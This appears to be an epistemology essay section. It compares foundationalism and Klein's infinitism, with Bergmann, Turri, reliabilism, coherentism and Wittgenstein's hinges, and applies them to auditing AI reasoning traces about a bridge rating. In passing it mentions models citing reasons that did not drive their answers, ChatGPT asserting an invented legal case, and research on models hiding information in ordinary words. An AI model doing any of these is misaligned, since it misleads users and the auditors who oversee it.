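Every audit stops somewhere. A debate about the bridge can end at a photograph, a financial auditor can stop at a document that looks genuine, and Lean stops at its kernel. That doesn't settle the dispute between foundationalists and infinitists, which is about the status of the last reason. Aristotle used a similar observation against infinitism. He said that people who demand a reason for everything show by their own actions that they don't believe they need one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the misdescription objection and reports that it has had less influence than his other objections to infinitism. That is not surprising, since infinitists agree that people stop.

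Engelsma's *Arbitrary Foundations?* distinguishes two claims that are both called foundationalism. Dialectical foundationalists say that a person who is repeatedly asked for reasons may at some point stop giving them. Epistemic foundationalists say that chains of justified beliefs end in basic beliefs. Howard-Snyder and Coffman's *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism* describes these as beliefs that get their justification from something other than the person's other beliefs.

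So stopping at a reason doesn't make it basic. If the haulier stops at "the sign reads 40" because time has run out, that last reason is a foundation only if something justifies it, such as the driver's clear view of the sign. A model's guess that the rating is 40 could also be the last reason in a trace, but no foundationalist would call it a foundation.

### Does Klein let beliefs rest on unjustified ones?

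Michael Bergmann's objection to Klein, first published in 2007, concerns these last reasons. Klein holds that a belief is doxastically justified only if the believer has given enough reasons for it. Suppose a driver believes that the bridge will hold her truck because it is rated for 40 tonnes, and believes that it is rated for 40 tonnes because the sign reads 40. If she stops there, she has given no reason for her belief about the sign, so by Klein's standard that belief isn't doxastically justified. Yet Klein allows it to help justify the other two.

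A foundationalist can say that seeing the sign justifies the third belief, and a sceptic can say that none of the three is justified. Klein seems to need the first two to be justified and the third to be unjustified. Bergmann returned to the subject in "Klein and the Regress Argument", a chapter of Turri and Klein's *Ad infinitum* (2014), where he argues that Klein's position is neither infinitism nor foundationalism, and that foundationalism is better.

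Klein replies that he can't be a foundationalist, because he denies that any belief is immune to further questioning. This answers only part of the objection. Bergmann complains that the last belief lacks justification, and a belief can lack justification and still be open to question.

Klein has a better reply, which distinguishes a reason that has no support from one whose support the believer hasn't yet given. If a reliable process produced the driver's belief about the sign, then "this belief came from a reliable process" is a good reason for it, whether or not she has said so. A reliably formed belief therefore always has at least one further reason. If the rest of the series is also available to her, the belief about the sign has propositional justification, but she hasn't done the reasoning that would make it doxastically justified. This makes her last reason much less arbitrary. But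 it also means that Klein, like a foundationalist, uses her good eyesight to distinguish her from a driver who guessed.

Bergmann also pressed Klein about basing beliefs on reasons. In a passage of his reply that Lo Guercio translates, Klein accepted that a justified belief must be "based" on a reason. But Turri notes in *An Infinitist Account of Doxastic Justification* that Klein also suggests a person bases a belief on a reason by having the reason available and citing it. That standard is too weak for an auditor, because a model can cite a reason that had no effect on its answer. In *How to be an infinitist about doxastic justification* (2007), Klein says that he and Bergmann still disagree about some of these issues.

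Klein grants that the chain of causes behind a belief can have a foundation, since some beliefs are caused by perceptions or memories and not by other beliefs. He denies that the chain of reasons must end there too. The same distinction applies to a language model. Its answer results from its weights and the prompt, but an auditor who traces the answer back to the prompt can still ask whether the prompt's claims are true.

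### What makes three reasons the start of a good series?

Turri raises a further problem for infinitists who let people stop early. He imagines Samira, who knows something and has given three reasons for it, which is enough in her context. Infinitely many series begin with those three reasons. Some continue with good reasons, and others go wrong at the fourth step. In the bridge example, the three reasons might be that the bridge is rated for 40 tonnes, that the sign gives this figure, and that the road authority put up the sign. The fourth could be "an engineer inspected the bridge" or "officials never make mistakes". The problem is to explain why Samira's reasons belong to a good series rather than a bad one when she has stated only the first three.

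Turri rejects the obvious answer, that Samira would give the good fourth reason if someone asked, then a good fifth, and so on. Suppose she is defending the belief "I will never justify a belief beyond the 100th step". Most people could know this about themselves. But if Samira ever reached the 1,000th step, she would have overwhelming evidence that the belief was false, and she would be right to stop defending it. So what she would do that far along the series can't explain why she is justified now. Turri makes the same point by imagining himself at his 201st birthday party, still giving reasons for his belief that he won't live past 200.

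His solution is that Samira is justified because she produced her three reasons through a good way of thinking, not by guessing. He points out that foundationalists and coherentists can say something similar. A foundationalist might say that a belief is properly based on an experience if the experience caused it through the person's reliable habit of trusting her senses. Infinitists are therefore no worse off than their rivals, but the solution gives them no advantage either, because the difference between Samira and a lucky guesser is how they found their first three reasons.

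A written record doesn't show this difference, because a model that guessed all three reasons about the bridge could produce the same text as one that worked them out.

### Is the answer justified or only defensible?

Fumerton concedes that infinitists may have a plausible account of what makes a belief defensible, but denies that they have explained what makes it justified. A belief can have one of these properties without the other. A skilled advocate can defend a false claim against every question from people who have no access to the records. A driver who read the sign carefully last month may have forgotten where she got the figure of 40 and so be unable to defend her belief, though many foundationalists would still call it justified.

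Like the advocate's audience, an auditor who only reads the trace and asks follow-up questions learns only that the model can defend its answer against the questions she thought of. ChatGPT passed this kind of test when it told a lawyer that an invented case was real. To find out whether the claim has good support, she has to look at something else, such as the weighbridge ticket.

Mathematics is a partial exception. If a trace contains a complete proof and the auditor accepts the axioms, checking the text is enough to establish that the theorem is true. The text still doesn't show that the model gave its answer because of the proof.

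Klein could object that infinitism is about more than what people can say to their critics. Engelsma explains that Klein requires reasons to be available in two senses. A reason is objectively available if it meets some standard of quality, for example by making the claim very probable. It is subjectively available if it is properly connected to what the person already believes. Klein gives an example of a reason that fails the first test, in which someone argues that all fish wear army boots because fish have fins and anything with fins wears army boots.

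This is a good answer to the charge that infinitists care only about debating. It doesn't help someone auditing text alone, because the objective test usually depends on facts about the world. If the road authority's files happen to confirm the model's guess that the bridge is rated for 40 tonnes, the guess might pass the objective test but fail the subjective one, because the model had no evidence for it.

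### Stopping at a reliable process

Austere reliabilists, whom Klein opposes, hold that a belief needs no further reason if a reliable process produced it. Expert chicken sexers can tell male chicks from female ones, and Klein accepts that they have a kind of knowledge even if they can't say how they do it. A judge model that was nearly always right about proofs but gave no explanations would be similar, and a reliabilist auditor could stop at its verdict.

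Deciding which process to assess is difficult. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a model correctly reads 98% of road signs in photographs, but only 60% of those in blurred photographs. The haulier's photograph is blurred, so the 60% figure seems more relevant. But the photograph also shows a wet sign at dusk. If the auditor keeps narrowing the description, soon no other cases will be left from which to calculate a success rate.

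An auditor also has to tell someone else whether to rely on the process. On the austere view, a reliable weighbridge can justify the haulier's belief about the truck's weight even if nobody has ever tested the weighbridge. That would be little help to an auditor who had to sign the report. What Klein calls embellished reliabilism suits her better, because it allows a reliable process to provide some warrant and careful reflection on that process to provide more. Ernest Sosa, whom Klein quotes, says there is a sense in which a supermarket door "knows" when someone approaches, but that human knowledge is more sophisticated because people can reflect on what they know. An auditor can use a weighbridge's calibration certificate to reflect on whether it is reliable.

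### Stopping when independent checks agree

A coherentist auditor might stop once the sign, the inspection report and the map of lorry routes all agree. Klein compares the crude version of coherentism to basketball players passing a ball round a circle. We can easily see how the ball moves, but not how it got there. Holistic coherentists avoid this problem because they hold that beliefs don't pass justification to one another.

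Even so, agreement is worth little if the sources have no credibility of their own. Suppose the bridge could have any of ten ratings, all equally likely at the start, and two sources both say 40:

| How the sources work | Chance that 40 is right |
|---|---|
| Each is independently right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine ratings | 99.9% |
| The first is right 90% of the time, and the second copies it | 90% |
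| Each independently picks a rating at random | 10% |

In the last row, agreement does not change the chance. An auditor who stops because two checks agree is therefore relying on each check to be better than a random guess. A foundationalist will say that this initial credibility is the foundation. A holistic coherentist can answer that "road signs are usually right" is one more belief in the set, supported by the rest. Either way, the auditor has to find out whether the checks are independent and how often they are right.

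### Stopping at what nobody doubts

Alternatively, a stopping point may be like a hinge, which must stay in place for a door to turn. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this comparison in *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the end of his life. People don't doubt some propositions within a given inquiry, because doubting them would leave no way to settle anything else. The haulier doesn't investigate whether the figures on the weighbridge ticket rearranged themselves overnight. Someone who took that possibility seriously couldn't use tickets, reports or signs to check anything.

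On a common reading, a hinge is part of the background that allows people to justify other things, but it isn't justified itself, so it isn't a basic belief. It also differs from the items marked "assumed" in the haulier's record, each of which came with a way to test it.

Klein thinks that such propositions are bedrock only in a context. "I have never been on the moon" needed no defence when Wittgenstein was writing, but we can easily imagine circumstances in which someone would have to give reasons for it. He thinks foundationalists have mistaken a point where stopping is almost always legitimate for one where it always is. Hinge theorists can accept that hinges change, so this objection is stronger against permanent foundations than against hinges.

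Anyone who reads a reasoning trace relies on the words having roughly their usual meanings. This assumption works as a hinge for the haulier, but it can't be one for researchers who study whether models hide information in ordinary words, because they are testing it.

*Finite Reasons Without Foundations* (2014) proposes a related view called Framework Reasons. It keeps Klein's bans on arbitrary and circular reasoning but avoids an infinite regress by letting context determine whether one thing is a reason for another. An example of Klein's suggests how this could work. In one conversation, "Jones owns a Ford" can be a reason to think that Jones owns a car, and in another, "Jones owns a car" can be one of the reasons to think that Jones owns a Ford, without either conversation being circular. Similarly, the inspection report could support the sign on Monday, and the sign could support the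 report on Thursday, when someone asks whether the report is about the right bridge.

This is reasonable in conversation but risky in a permanent record. If the haulier files both answers, a later reader may see the sign and the report cited in support of each other and conclude that the rating has two independent sources. An auditor who reuses old answers should check the combined file for circular reasoning that was not present in any single conversation.

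### Justified for now

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished justification from warrant, and an auditor might hope to have either when she stops. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2013) quote his account in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*. A belief is justified at a stage of reasoning if the reasoning so far is correct, even if the person will have to give the belief up after further reasoning. A proposition is warranted if an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and resources, starting from the same situation, would ultimately believe it.

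Suppose the haulier adds the empty truck's 12 tonnes to the load of 24 and concludes that the truck is under the limit. The haulier also knows that today's truck is pulling a 5-tonne trailer, but hasn't yet thought of it. The conclusion may be justified at this stage, but it isn't warranted, because an ideal reasoner with the same information would get 41 tonnes. A colleague's report of a sign that reads 30 would be different, because it would give the haulier new information and the ideal reasoner a new starting point.

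Foundationalists and infinitists can both use this distinction. Stopping gives the auditor a belief justified at a stage, and neither side has to claim that it gives her more. Baroni and colleagues describe finite arguments as at best a "snapshot" of a debate that could continue.

More reasoning doesn't always bring a verdict closer, either. Baroni and colleagues use the example of Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot is ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. When it gets close, the rule that it must protect itself makes it retreat. Once it is far enough away, the rule that it must obey orders sends it back. Each argument overturns the one before, so the robot never settles on a decision.

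Programs that weigh arguments need a way to handle such cases. One system that Baroni and colleagues describe forbids any argument that only reuses premises from earlier in the same line of dispute. This reduces the dispute about the chicken and the egg to two arguments, although the system's designers say the dispute remains infinite and unresolved. In another system, only finite arguments can be acceptable, but infinite ones can still prevent other claims from being justified. A short record may therefore end where it does because of a rule about what to write down, not because the reasons ran out.

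### Can every theory accept that answers help?

Foundationalists and coherentists can agree with Klein that a believer can always improve her position by answering another question, though he regards this as an advantage of infinitism. A foundationalist can say that seeing the sign partly justifies the driver's belief, and that explaining why her eyesight is reliable justifies it further. A coherentist can say that each good answer adds to her set of beliefs and makes it more coherent. Both can allow this to continue for as long as anyone has questions. If so, the fact that answers help is no reason to prefer infinitism.

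Klein's argument does count against foundationalists who say that all justification comes from basic beliefs and that reasoning only passes it on. But foundationalists needn't say this, and Klein himself notes that they can let further reasons add to a basic belief's justification. Some infinitists have also moved toward foundationalism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemology and the Regress Problem*, Aikin's version of infinitism makes foundational support from experience necessary for justification, though not sufficient. Klein proposed his own compromise in a 2014 essay, which Rutgers University's *Peter Klein* lists as "A Proposed Rapprochement between Infinitism and Foundationalism". He allows that a belief can be basic in one context but not in another.

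Infinitists could also say that stopping is irrelevant to their theory. *Propositional Justification and Infinitism* (2017) argues that infinitism is essentially a theory of propositional justification, and that no such theory implies a theory of doxastic justification. On this view, infinitists need only say that endless reasons exist and are available, and they can leave it to others to explain when a person may stop. This would avoid Bergmann's objection, but Klein would need a different argument for infinitism, because his dialogue between Fred and Sally is about doxastic justification and he concedes that foundationalism might be correct about the propositional kind.

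### Two auditors at the bridge

Suppose a foundationalist and an infinitist audit the same crossing. Both check the truck's weight, ask for the missing rule about axles, and reject a rating that the model guessed. Both stop at the driver's report that she read 40 on the sign in good light. The foundationalist writes "seen by the driver" and considers the entry complete. The infinitist writes the same thing and adds what she would check next, such as the truck's dashboard camera recording.

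The table shows what each would do with this entry later:

| What happens | Foundationalist | Infinitist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises a question | Keeps the entry | Keeps the entry |
| A colleague reports a sign that reads 30 | Reopens the audit | Reopens the audit |
| An inquiry asks whether the driver misread the sign, and a recording exists | Watches it, although the entry was already justified | Watches it, because the entry now needs a further reason |
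| The inquiry asks the same question, but no further reason is available | Can keep the entry | Withdraws the entry, or at least trusts it less |

Their actions clearly differ only in the last row. Under Klein's stricter position, an infinitist would withdraw the entry, but under his more lenient one, they would only trust it less. Such cases are rare. The driver's last eye test and her record of reading other signs would both be further reasons to believe that she read the sign correctly.

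A foundationalist could even agree with the infinitist in the last row. Engelsma argues that foundationalists can require an available reason for every basic belief while denying that the belief's justification depends on that reason. A foundationalist auditor who adopted this rule would also want to know where to find the recording or the eye test before closing the file. The two auditors would disagree about why the driver's belief was justified, but their records could be identical.
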